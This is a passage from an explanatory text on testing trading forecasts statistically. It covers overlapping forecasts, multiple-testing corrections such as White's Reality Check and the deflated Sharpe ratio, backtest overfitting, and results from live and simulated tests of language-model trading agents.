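These numbers assume independent forecasts, and many tests have far fewer independent forecasts than they seem to. For example, a model might forecast the return over the next 12 months, every month. Twenty years of data contain 229 such 12-month windows, but at most 20 of them don't overlap. Neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 months, so if monthly returns are independent and average zero, the two yearly returns have a correlation of 0.92 and the same sign 87 percent of the time.

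If the model's prediction rarely changes, one wrong forecast usually comes with several more. Given the correlations between all the windows, the 229 forecasts carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. Suppose that 160 of them, or 70 percent, are right. That is six standard errors above coin-tossing if the forecasts are treated as independent, but only two with 26 effective forecasts. The 70 percent accuracy is also below the 75 percent of calendar years in which the US market has risen.

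The damage depends on how slowly the predictions change. If the model switched direction at random every month, its errors would be uncorrelated even though the windows overlap. Long-horizon models rarely do this, because inputs such as the dividend yield move slowly.

### Why profit takes longer to establish than accuracy

The usual test of whether an average return is above zero divides it by its standard error. The result is the t-statistic, for which the cut-off is again about 1.645. For a trading strategy with independent returns it is approximately

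*t* = yearly Sharpe ratio × √years

If a classifier is right 55 percent of the time, and equally often on small and large moves, it takes 271 trading days to show that its accuracy is above 50 percent. On a share that moves 0.8 percent on an average day, with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, its average profit before costs is 0.08 percent a day. Showing that this profit is above zero takes 423 days, because the varying size of the moves adds noise that doesn't affect accuracy. Costs of 0.04 percent a day halve the profit but leave the noise unchanged, which raises the time needed to 1,691 days, or 6.7 years. A classifier that is more accurate on large moves would need less time, but costs would still lengthen it.

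López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, tabulates how long a record must be before a Sharpe ratio differs from zero at the 95 percent level, assuming daily returns that follow a normal distribution:

| Measured yearly Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.83 |
| 1 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 0.44 |

Showing that a strategy is better than an already good one takes longer. A strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 2 needs 2.73 years of returns before that ratio differs significantly from 1.

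A strategy with occasional large losses, such as the option seller's in the earlier section, also needs a longer record to show that its Sharpe ratio is above zero. López de Prado gives the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns were normal, his formula would give a 98.2 percent probability that the true ratio is above zero. The probability falls to 91.3 percent because the fund's returns have strong negative skewness, which means that the extreme months are mostly losses. A third year with the same statistics would raise it to 95.3 percent.

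### A Sharpe ratio of 2.43 over 158 days

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, asked an AI model to search the web every night and score the shares of about 1,000 large US companies by attractiveness. Each morning from April 2025 to January 2026, a simulated portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring shares at the opening price and held them until the next opening. It gained about 50 percent, while the Russell 1000 index of the same companies gained about 26 percent. The model scored the shares before the returns occurred, so the outcomes could not have been in its training data or search results.

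The study gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.43. It contains almost 156,000 forecasts, but the portfolio has only 158 daily returns, or 0.63 years. So

*t* = 2.43 × √0.63 = 1.92

which passes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level but just misses a two-sided one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio runs from about zero to 4.9.

The draft, which Chen and Pu call preliminary, is also inconsistent. In the text, the Sharpe ratio is 2.43 and the daily return after adjusting for six common sources of share returns is 0.184 percent, with a t-statistic of 2.46. In the tables, the Sharpe ratio is 3.23 and the adjusted daily return is 0.334 percent, with a t-statistic of 2.96. Using a Sharpe ratio of 3.23 would raise the result of the first calculation to 2.56.

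They also tested scores for longer horizons. In the tables, the top-20 portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 3.23 for the one-day score, 1.41 for one week, 0.52 for one month and 0.23 for three months. The headline result is the best of the four. If four unrelated strategies had no skill, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 over 158 days. The four portfolios probably overlap, which would lower that figure. The evidence for some skill is reasonable, but the test is too short to tell an excellent strategy from a mediocre one.

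### The best of many strategies

The allowance for picking the best result grows with the number of attempts. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of *N* independent strategies that all have a true ratio of zero:

expected best = [(1 − *γ*) × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* × *z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*))] / √years

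Here *γ* is 0.5772, *e* is 2.718, and *z*(*x*) is the point below which a share *x* of a standard normal distribution lies.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

A researcher who tries 100 worthless strategies on one year of data should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. Bailey and colleagues advise trying no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data, because beyond that the best is almost sure to reach a ratio of 1 by luck.

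Repeated testing can inflate accuracy just as easily. If 100 people each toss a coin to predict the same 40 days, the luckiest will typically get about 28 right. A researcher who reports only that record would show 70 percent accuracy, but the same method would be expected to get only half of later days right.

A researcher can easily try 100 strategies without noticing, since five sets of inputs, five training periods and four buying thresholds already make 100 combinations. *Backtesting* points out that a t-statistic of 2 is good evidence for one variable tested alone but not for the best of 100 variables.

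### White's Reality Check

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark, such as holding the index. It needs the return of the benchmark and of every strategy the researcher tried, for every day of the test. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the benchmark's return from each strategy's return on every day, average the differences, and note the largest average.
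2. Draw days at random from the test period, in blocks so that runs of similar days stay together, until there are as many as in the original. Use the same days for all strategies.
3. For each strategy, take its average difference over the drawn days and subtract its original average. This removes any real advantage and leaves only the noise. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat the drawing many times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest result is at least as high as the largest average in the first step.

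Suppose that the best of 100 strategies beats the benchmark with a t-statistic of 2.5. Tested alone, it would have a p-value of 0.6 percent. If the strategies are unrelated and equally volatile, the Reality Check gives a p-value of about 46 percent, meaning that the best of 100 strategies with no skill would do this well almost half the time. If the strategies are nearly identical, the p-value stays close to 0.6 percent, because the researcher has in effect tried only one. The test draws the same days for all strategies, so it accounts for how similar they are without a count of independent attempts.

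The Reality Check can be too strict when the list includes many poor strategies, because it treats each one as if it were as good as the benchmark. In 2005 Peter Hansen published a refinement, the Superior Predictive Ability test. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that this test centres the random results differently and so detects real skill more often.

### A Reality Check on direction classifiers

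In *Technical analysis with machine learning classification algorithms*, Chu (2023) applied a Reality Check to classifiers that predict whether a fund tracking the S&P 500 will rise or fall the next day. The inputs included interest rates, 45 technical indicators (formulas applied to past prices and volume) and 58 patterns that traders look for in price charts. Chu retrained the models every day on the previous 1,000 days, producing 1,818 forecasts from April 2015 to July 2022. The simulated trader held the fund after an "up" forecast and cash otherwise.

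Chu tested whether each of 70 trading methods performed at least as well as all the others. All the methods used LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees, but they differed in their inputs, the penalty for errors during training and the score used to choose between versions of the model. The test was least likely to reject methods that used a trading result, such as the Sharpe ratio, as this score. At the 10 percent level, it rejected about eight in ten of the methods that used accuracy.

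This Reality Check ranks the methods against each other, so the best method can pass it and still return less than the index. Chu separately compared the methods with holding the fund, over 1,718 trading sessions of 100 days. At low trading costs, some methods won more than 60 percent of their trades in more than half of the sessions, but the best methods beat holding the fund in only slightly over half. For 14 of the methods, the median yearly return relative to the fund ranged from −12.6 to +0.1 percentage points at a cost of half a basis point per trade. At 5 basis points, the highest of the 14 medians was −3.2 percentage points.

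The share of winning trades may also be overstated. The printed formula divides the number of days with a positive return by the number of days in the fund. The first count would include days in cash that earned interest, but the second excludes all days in cash.

The sessions overlap heavily, since each starts one day after the last. The 1,818 forecasts contain only 18 non-overlapping sessions of 100 days, so beating the fund in slightly over half of the sessions is much like winning 10 out of 18. Most of the gains came in volatile periods, especially the crash of early 2020, which is a single event.

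### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The Reality Check needs the daily returns of every strategy. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, needs the daily returns of the chosen strategy only, plus the number of attempts and how widely their Sharpe ratios varied. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* writes it as

*DSR* = Φ((*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g* × *SR* + (*k* − 1)/4 × *SR*²))

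*SR* is the daily Sharpe ratio, *T* the number of days and *g* the skewness. The kurtosis, *k*, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. *SR*₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of *N* unskilled strategies. It equals the bracket in the formula above times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts. The result is a probability, and researchers usually want it to be above 95 percent.

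*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through an example with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, about five years. The skewness is −3 and the kurtosis 10. The researcher tried 100 strategies, whose yearly Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. Then

*SR*₀ = √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year, or 0.113 a day

The strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.157 a day, or 2.5 annualized. Over five years, that would be overwhelming evidence for a strategy tested alone. After 100 attempts, however, the deflated ratio is 0.90, which fails the 95 percent standard. It would be 0.99 after 10 attempts, and 0.94 after 100 attempts if returns were normally distributed.

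When the test period is short, *SR*₀ can be too high for any strategy to reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded every test the researchers ran, and the count stood at 545 when they evaluated their planned strategies on 139 days of data. This gives a daily *SR*₀ of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above the Sharpe ratio of any strategy in the study. Further exploration brought the count to 1,620, which raised *SR*₀ again.

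Attempts are hard to count because the formula assumes that they are independent, and a hundred slightly different versions of one rule are not. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the number of effectively independent attempts. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that selection has inflated it. Because the 852 portfolios are correlated, the paper treats the bar for 852 independent attempts as an upper limit. Most published studies don't state the number of attempts, so readers can't apply the correction.

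### The probability of backtest overfitting

A backtest is overfitted when the researcher has chosen the strategy that best fits chance patterns in the past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measure how often the strategy that performs best on one part of the data performs poorly on the rest. Like the Reality Check, their method requires the returns of every strategy tried.

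The researcher divides the test period into an even number of blocks, for example 16, and picks 8 of them. The researcher then finds the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on those 8 blocks, ranks it against the others on the remaining 8, and repeats this for all 12,870 ways to pick 8 blocks out of 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the selected strategy ranks below the median on the remaining blocks. If the strategies are equally worthless and unrelated, it should be about 50 percent, because performance on one half then doesn't predict performance on the other.

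In one of the paper's examples, the winner has a 74 percent probability of ranking below the median on the blocks not used to select it. The winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the blocks used to select them, but about 78 percent of them had negative ratios on the other blocks. For a real investment strategy, the winner ranked below the median in only 4 percent of cases and lost money in about 3 percent.

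A low probability of overfitting shows that the selection worked, but not that the strategy makes money, because the best of a bad group can rank first in both halves of the data and still lose money in both. The method also can't detect information from the future. If smoothed prices leak the next day's move into all the strategies, the one that uses the leak best will rank first in every half, and the probability of overfitting will be close to zero.

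### Fading after publication

A strategy can pass all of these tests and still stop working. In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined variables that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. They compared each variable's returns in three periods: the original sample, the time between the end of the sample and publication, and the time after publication. A fall in the second period suggests that the original result was partly luck, since few traders knew of it yet. A further fall after publication suggests that readers traded on the pattern and weakened it. McLean and Pontiff found both falls, and Chen and Pu describe the one after publication as substantial.

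Some of the decline would happen even if markets never changed. Suppose researchers test a predictor with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 on 20 years of data, and journals publish only results with a t-statistic above 2. The published ratios will average 0.65, because the weaker results go unpublished. In later data the ratio will average 0.5, a fall of 23 percent.

Measuring how much returns fade requires many predictors, because the returns of a single one are too noisy. If a predictor has a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 20 years and the ratio then falls to 0.5, it takes almost 24 more years for the difference to become significant at the 5 percent level.

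Patterns that last only a day seem to have faded most. Chen and Pu cite a 2014 study by Tarun Chordia and colleagues as evidence that the daily profits from known patterns had largely vanished since the early 2000s, and they present their own result as an exception. The Sharpe ratio of Lopez-Lira and Tang's news strategy fell every year from 2021 to 2024, which is more consistent with the 2014 finding.

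Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Heje Pedersen reached a more favourable conclusion about published predictors in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They rebuilt a large set of them with a single method and concluded that most can be replicated and also work in other countries. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang had found in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020) that most fail once the smallest companies are given less weight. The two studies built their portfolios differently, which can decide the result, as the previous section showed.

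A predictor can replicate even though its returns have faded. Replication studies test whether a predictor's average return is reliably different from zero, often over a period that includes the original data. McLean and Pontiff measured how much of that return remained afterwards. A predictor that earned 8 percent a year for 30 years and 3 percent a year for the next 10 has averaged 6.75 percent and will probably replicate, but a trader who starts now should expect something nearer 3 percent, before costs.

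A classifier can stay accurate after it stops being profitable, because traders have no reason to compete away a pattern that costs more to trade than it earns. That may be why Sirignano and Cont's order-book network stayed accurate for so long.

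## How practitioners evaluate a directional forecast

Traders evaluate a directional forecast by the portfolio that follows it. TraderMath's *Risk-Adjusted Evaluation*, a lesson in an online trading course, recommends judging the portfolio after position sizes and costs, and using accuracy only while the model is in development. The evaluation usually goes in this order:

1. Fix the label, the time of each forecast and the first price at which a trader could act on it.
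2. Choose the benchmarks.
3. Test the model on data from after its training period.
4. Turn the forecasts into positions.
5. Subtract trading costs.
6. Measure risk, and separate out the return that comes from known factors.
7. Trade on paper, then with a small amount of money.
8. Monitor the live results.

The order matters because an early mistake carries through to every later figure. For example, a wrong trading price in step 1 produces a wrong Sharpe ratio in step 6.

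Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, advise researchers to start even earlier, with an economic reason to expect the pattern. They illustrate the risk of not having one with a strategy that bought US shares with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and sold short those with U. It did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. Over the whole period it earned nearly 6 percent a year beyond what known factors explain, and it traded so rarely that trading costs hardly mattered. They had found it by searching through thousands of pairs of letters, and with that many candidates, some will also pass a test on later data by luck.

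### The trading price and the benchmarks

For each forecast, the researcher records when its inputs became public and the first price available afterwards. *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the price of European carbon permits with a cut-off of 17:00 London time. US markets close after that, so each day's US closing prices are used only in the next day's forecast.

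In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much careless timing can inflate a trading rule's returns. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade in 2026 when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from close to close, but lost 6.7 basis points when Wang used the publication time and traded from the next open. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines appeared to earn 103.0 basis points each with date matching, but lost 8.3 with publication times.

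Wang also built an automatic check for future information leaking into a model's inputs. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and rebuilds the inputs. If any input up to that day changes, there is a leak. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, as long as the chosen days were ones on which the model made a decision. When they were fixed points in the test period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

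Practitioners compare a directional forecast with benchmarks such as always predicting the more common direction, holding one position throughout, and following a simple trading rule. These benchmarks need to use the same assets as the model. Wang's 56 companies are large today, and investing equally in all of them returned 40.1 percent in 2020, against 17.2 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A model that picked from this list at random would probably have beaten the index that year. Wang therefore compared each decision with 1,000 random choices from the same industry sector on the same day.

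Few researchers document these choices fully. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on language models. None of the studies fully reported when information became available, how the researchers chose the assets or what it cost to trade. Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so the result doesn't show how common these omissions are across the field.

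### Walk-forward testing, purging and embargo

In walk-forward testing, the researcher trains the model on data up to a certain date, tests it on the next period, moves the date forward and repeats. With ten years of data, the first round might train on years 1 to 5 and test on year 6, and the second might train on years 1 to 6 and test on year 7. The results for years 6 to 10 then form one test record, in which every forecast uses only earlier data.

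Labels that cover several days can still cross the boundary between the training and test periods. Suppose the test starts on day 401 and each label covers the next 20 daily moves. The label for day 400 then depends on prices up to day 420, which nobody knew on day 401. Purging removes the training days whose labels overlap with test labels, which in this example are days 382 to 400.

Some researchers also train on data from after the test block, so that they can test on every part of the record. They have to purge on both sides of the block and leave out some further days after it, a gap called the embargo, because inputs such as moving averages still contain prices from the test. López de Prado described both methods in the 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* and suggested that an embargo of about 1 percent of the record is often enough. A model that uses a 200-day average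 may need a longer one.

Purging and embargo remove overlaps in the data, but they don't prevent a researcher from adjusting the model to the test results. Arnott and colleagues point out that a test is no longer out-of-sample if a researcher changes the model after it fails and tests it again on the same data. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using three separate periods. They trained their carbon model on data up to August 2024, chose its settings on the next eight months, and tested it on May to December 2025 without further changes.

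Repeated runs don't remove selection bias. Xu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Choosing the combination with the best average means choosing from 12 candidates, but choosing the best single run means choosing from 60, and the deflated Sharpe ratio then has to account for all 60.

Language models need a test period that starts after their training text ends. Without giving it any data, Wang asked one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, which way individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

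Arnott and colleagues argue that only live trading is truly out of sample, because researchers have lived through the test period and know roughly what happened. That seems right, but a frozen test on past data still costs far less than finding the same faults by trading real money.

### What the portfolio measures add

After choosing a rule that turns forecasts into positions, the researcher subtracts trading costs for every change in position. These costs can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models act as analysts and traders, where costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. The researcher then uses several other measures to find problems that accuracy and the Sharpe ratio don't reveal.

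Practitioners often calculate the information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and later returns, from ranks across all the shares on one date:

information coefficient = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a model ranks five shares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their returns rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. In practice, values are usually a few hundredths. The measure uses every forecast, including those for shares the trader never bought, so it can detect useful forecasts even when a small portfolio did badly by chance. But it doesn't account for trading costs, and the rank version also leaves out the size of returns.

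The profit factor, total gains divided by total losses, accounts for the size of gains and losses. In the ten-trade record with 70 percent accuracy, it is 7/9, or 0.78, so the trader lost money overall. The profit factor does not depend on the order of the trades.

Drawdown, the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far, depends on the order of returns. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, then to 90, then to 130 has a maximum drawdown of 25 percent. If its losing days had been spread out, its Sharpe ratio would be the same but its maximum drawdown would be smaller. A fund whose clients leave after a 20 percent drawdown would never have reached 130. But maximum drawdown depends on a single episode and tends to be larger in a longer test.

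Alpha is the return that remains after subtracting what the strategy earned from exposure to known factors, such as the whole market or shares with strong recent gains (momentum). The researcher estimates it with a regression:

return above cash = *α* + *β*₁ × market return above cash + *β*₂ × momentum return + … + noise

Suppose a strategy earned 12 percent a year above cash. Its *β* was 0.9 for the market, which earned 10 percent, and 0.4 for momentum, which earned 5 percent. These two exposures account for 9 + 2 = 11 percent, so alpha was 1 percent. An investor could have earned most of that 11 percent with cheap index funds.

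Wang ran this regression with four factors on 91 simulated portfolios that six language models managed. In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return. None of the runs had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. The standard error of a single run's alpha over one year was about 7.2 percentage points, so an alpha of 10 percent would not have been significant.

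Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can trade before its own effect on prices uses up the profit. For example, suppose a forecast earns 30 basis points per round trip before costs on a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, and spread and fees cost 4 basis points. Under the square-root rule, the price impact of the purchase and sale together costs 267 × √(order / daily volume) basis points. Profit in dollars is highest when the order is 0.42 percent of daily volume, and it falls to zero at 0.95 percent. If the share trades 100 million dollars a day, the most profitable order is about 420,000 dollars and earns about 370 dollars. A backtest that assumes a fixed percentage cost misses this limit because its percentage return is the same at any order size.

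### An audit of a 70 percent claim

Suppose an analyst receives a model with a reported accuracy of 70 percent over 500 days on a share-index future, which earns its profit in addition to the interest on cash. If the average size of the daily move is 60 basis points and the model is equally accurate on large and small moves, it should earn 60 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 24 basis points a day.

The analyst finds that the labels are based on returns from the previous day's close, but the forecasts arrive after the morning open. When returns are measured from the first price available after each forecast, the return-weighted accuracy is 53 percent and the average absolute move is 60 basis points. Trading costs 2 basis points a day, and the strategy's daily return has a standard deviation of 80 basis points.

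| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Profit before costs: 60 × (2 × 0.53 − 1) | 3.6 basis points a day |
| Profit after costs: 3.6 − 2 | 1.6 basis points a day |
| Yearly profit: 252 × 1.6 | about 4 percent |
| Sharpe ratio: 1.6/80 × √252 | 0.32 |
| t-statistic: 1.6/80 × √500 | 0.45 |

A strategy with an expected profit of zero after costs would do at least this well about a third of the time. At the same average profit, the t-statistic would take almost 27 years to reach 1.645. A drawdown of roughly 20 percent, or about five years of expected profit, would be normal over the 500 days.

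Market exposure could explain much of the remaining return. Suppose the model was long on 75 percent of days and short on the rest, so its average position was 0.5. If the index gained 3 basis points a day, a constant half-size long position would have earned 1.5 basis points a day with hardly any trading. The model's choice of days would then have added 2.1 basis points a day before costs. After costs it would have added 0.1, or about a quarter of a percent a year.

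*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) recommends using such a model only if its estimated gain over the alternative exceeds the cost of the strategy plus the possible error in the estimates for the model and the alternative. Here the alternative is cash, whose return is known, so only the error in the model's estimated profit matters. The standard error is 80/√500, or 3.6 basis points, and 1.645 times that is 5.9. With a cost of 2 basis points, the profit before costs would have to exceed 7.9 basis points a day, more than twice what the analyst found. The model may still contain some information, but the analyst has no good reason to put money into it.

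### Paper trading, small stakes and monitoring

In paper trading, the model makes decisions live but the orders are simulated. This exposes late data, software faults and inputs that were available only in the historical files, but it can't show whether real orders would trade at the assumed prices. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives this as the reason for running a contest between AI models with real money.

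A small live account quickly shows whether the assumed costs are right. If the gap between real and assumed prices has a standard deviation of 5 basis points, an extra cost of 1 basis point per trade becomes statistically significant after about 68 trades. The audited strategy's daily profits have a standard deviation of 80 basis points, so a loss of 1 basis point a day would take about 69 years to become significant in them.

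Profit is slow to show that a strategy has stopped working. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about one year out of six, so a bad year doesn't prove that it has failed. Traders can set limits on drawdown and position size beforehand, and check costs, turnover and factor exposures more often than profit. Arnott and colleagues advise against adjusting a live model because of poor recent results, since that usually fits it more closely to noise. Retraining on a schedule fixed in advance is different, because the walk-forward test already included it.

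Some decline in returns after publication is normal. Arnott and colleagues cite a study of eight popular factors that earned an average of 5.8 percent a year before publication and 2.4 percent afterwards, without deducting costs.

### Can a backtest on order-book data be trusted?

Historical order-book data record how the market reacted to other people's orders, but not how it would have reacted to the tester's. Briola and colleagues declined to run a backtest for this reason. Similarly, Xu and colleagues argue that subtracting costs from a fixed price history does not show how other traders would have responded. They suggest that simulated markets could help, but only if researchers check the simulated responses against real trades of a similar size.

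Noguer i Alonso shows that a trader who ignores the effect of their own position on returns can hold too much of an asset. Let *μ* be the asset's expected return, *σ*² its variance, *γ* the trader's risk aversion and *λ* the lasting effect of the trader's position on the return. A trader who keeps re-estimating the return but treats it as given will settle on a position of *μ*/(*λ* + *γσ*²), while the best position is *μ*/(2*λ* + *γσ*²). If *λ* equals *γσ*², the trader holds 50 percent more than the best position. The trader can't estimate *λ* by replaying past prices, because those prices don't react to the trader's position.

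The advantages of backtests are mostly practical. A researcher can repeat a backtest for every new model and on markets that rose, fell or crashed, whereas each live trading day happens only once. The historical data also contain much of what a small trader needs to estimate the price of a trade. For example, when 1,100 shares were on offer at the best ask, an order for 100 would almost certainly have filled at that price if it had arrived in time.

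Limit orders are much harder to simulate, but a researcher can calculate a best and a worst case. In the earlier example of a limit order that follows a 70 percent accurate forecast of a one-cent move, the best case is that every order trades, which gives a profit of 0.4 cents a share. The worst case is that an order trades only if the price then falls below it, so every purchase follows a wrong forecast and loses one cent a share. Since one case is a profit and the other a loss, the backtest alone can't establish whether the strategy makes money. With the fill rates assumed in that example, the true result was a loss of 0.32 cents a share.

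*PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a backtesting framework for markets in contracts on future events, reports the fill rate, which is the share of simulated orders that traded. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, had a fill rate of 84.4 percent and lost 2.77 percent, while a simple rule that bets on price reversals had a fill rate of 98.6 percent and gained 1.67 percent. The fill rate shows readers how often the backtest assumed orders would trade, but only real orders can show whether that assumption is accurate.

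A careful backtest gives useful evidence about strategies that use small market orders and hold positions for minutes or longer. For limit orders and large orders, the backtest's omission of how the market responds to the trader's own orders can matter more than the profit, so these strategies need a small live test before anyone claims they make money.

### Training on direction, return size or profit

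The earlier comparisons of direction with return size left out a third option, which is to train the model directly on trading profit. The model then chooses a position instead of making a forecast, and training adjusts it to increase

position × later return − cost × change in position

Training a model on profit has the advantage of including costs and position sizes. If a share will rise 8 basis points on average and a round trip costs 10, a direction classifier should predict "up", but a model trained on profit should not trade. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues similarly trained their futures models on the Sharpe ratio.

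The disadvantage of training a model on daily profit is that most of that profit is luck. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresee to Trade* that as the period gets shorter, the expected return shrinks faster than the random movement around it. For a share with an expected return of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 16 percent, the expected return is half the volatility over a year but only about 1/32 of it over a day. The model can also learn simply to hold shares because they rose during training.

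Liu and colleagues train their model on both forecasts and trading profit. It learns to forecast each share's return over the next five days relative to the other shares. For the profit target, five simulated accounts start with the same cash and shares and trade through the same past prices, and each is scored on its profit relative to the group's average. This reduces the effect of market moves common to all five accounts.

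The model was trained on data from 2013 to 2018 and tested on January 2019 to August 2021, with a fee of 1 basis point per trade. On 30 large US companies, it returned 75.3 percent, against 54.7 percent for the best of eight other methods that learn from trading results and 51.7 percent for holding the shares. On large Japanese companies, it returned 48.5 percent, against 36.4 percent for holding the shares, but its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.62 against 0.70). The results favour adding a forecast to training for profit, though they come from one period with low trading fees.

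The carbon study is a good argument for predicting return size. Chen and colleagues trained their model to predict price levels one to five days ahead. It did not reliably predict whether the price would rise the next day, so it would probably have failed an accuracy test. But in simulations with trading costs, its forecasts helped a company that had to buy 100,000 permits within a few days, reducing the purchase cost by 8.5 to 38.5 basis points compared with buying equal amounts each day.

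Unlike the other targets, direction labels prevent a single crash from dominating the training, because a crash counts as one fall regardless of its size. This matters most when data are scarce and extreme returns are common, and it may partly explain why Cheng, Shang and Zhao found that direction models did better on monthly returns.

Whatever the target, a trader who takes an estimate at face value will trade too much. Noguer i Alonso shows that the best correction multiplies the estimate by *q*/(*q* + *p*), where *q* is the variance of the true signal and *p* is the variance of the estimation error. If the error variance is three times the signal variance, the corrected estimate is a quarter of the original. None of these studies compares all three targets on the same data with the same costs, so it is unclear which is best. Training on profit seems most promising where data is plentiful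 and trading costs determine the result, as in intraday trading.

### Live tests of AI models

Nof1's Alpha Arena contest is the best-known live test. Six language models each received 10,000 dollars to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts have no expiry date and allow leveraged long and short positions. The models received prices, trading volume and technical indicators but no news, and made a decision every two to three minutes.

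According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, the contest lasted 17 days from 18 October 2025, and only two models made money. iWeaver, a website that summarised the results, gives win rates for both. Qwen3 Max won about 30.2 percent of its 43 trades and returned 22.3 percent. DeepSeek V3.1 won about 24.4 percent of its 41 trades and returned 4.89 percent. To profit at these win rates, Qwen needed an average gain more than 2.3 times its average loss, and DeepSeek needed one more than 3.1 times its average loss.

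The other four lost heavily. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports losses of $3,081 for Claude, $4,531 for Grok, $5,671 for Gemini and $6,267 for ChatGPT. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude only 38. Nof1 said that in early runs the models traded too often and fees erased their small gains. It also lists the small samples and short period among the contest's flaws. Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude made only about 40 trades each, too few to rank them.

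In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each traded 100,000 dollars on live prices for currencies, metals and a share index over six weeks from April 2026. A newer Qwen model gained 9.9 percent. A newer DeepSeek model lost 15.1 percent and came last, although its predecessor had come second in the earlier Alpha Arena test. The announcement does not include win rates.

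Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the largest record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a study of two groups of AI agents on their own company's platforms. In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded real money in 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2 percent finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so buying and then selling cost 4.6 percent. At that cost, a trader with 70 percent accuracy needs an average move of 11.5 percent to break even.

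The second group traded perpetual futures from June 2026, mostly on paper accounts with live prices. Barton and colleagues compared it in August with retail traders on the same exchange:

| | AI agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| **Round trips with a gain, over four days** | 41% | 50% |
| **Median return per round trip** | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| **Accounts in profit over a week** | 15% | 53% |

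Between June 8 and July 26, the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Real losses would probably have been larger, because the simulation left out slippage (the difference between the expected and actual price) and the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other.

A classifier scored on whether the price ever moved its way would have looked much better than the agents' trades did. Within a day, 43.2 percent of the agents' positions had moved at least 3 percent in their favour, but almost half of those still closed at a loss. The agents also used the same median leverage of 5 times in calm and turbulent markets.

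*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on historical data from after their training. Each started with $100,000 and traded shares of 20 large US companies over 82 days, from March to June 2025. Eight beat the 0.4 percent gain from investing equally in all 20 companies, but the best gained only 2.5 percent. The study reports no win rates and leaves out trading costs, which could erase differences this small. The choice of companies also changed the results. Kimi-K2, which had the best overall score, gained 1.9 percent with 20 companies but lost 4.6 percent with five.

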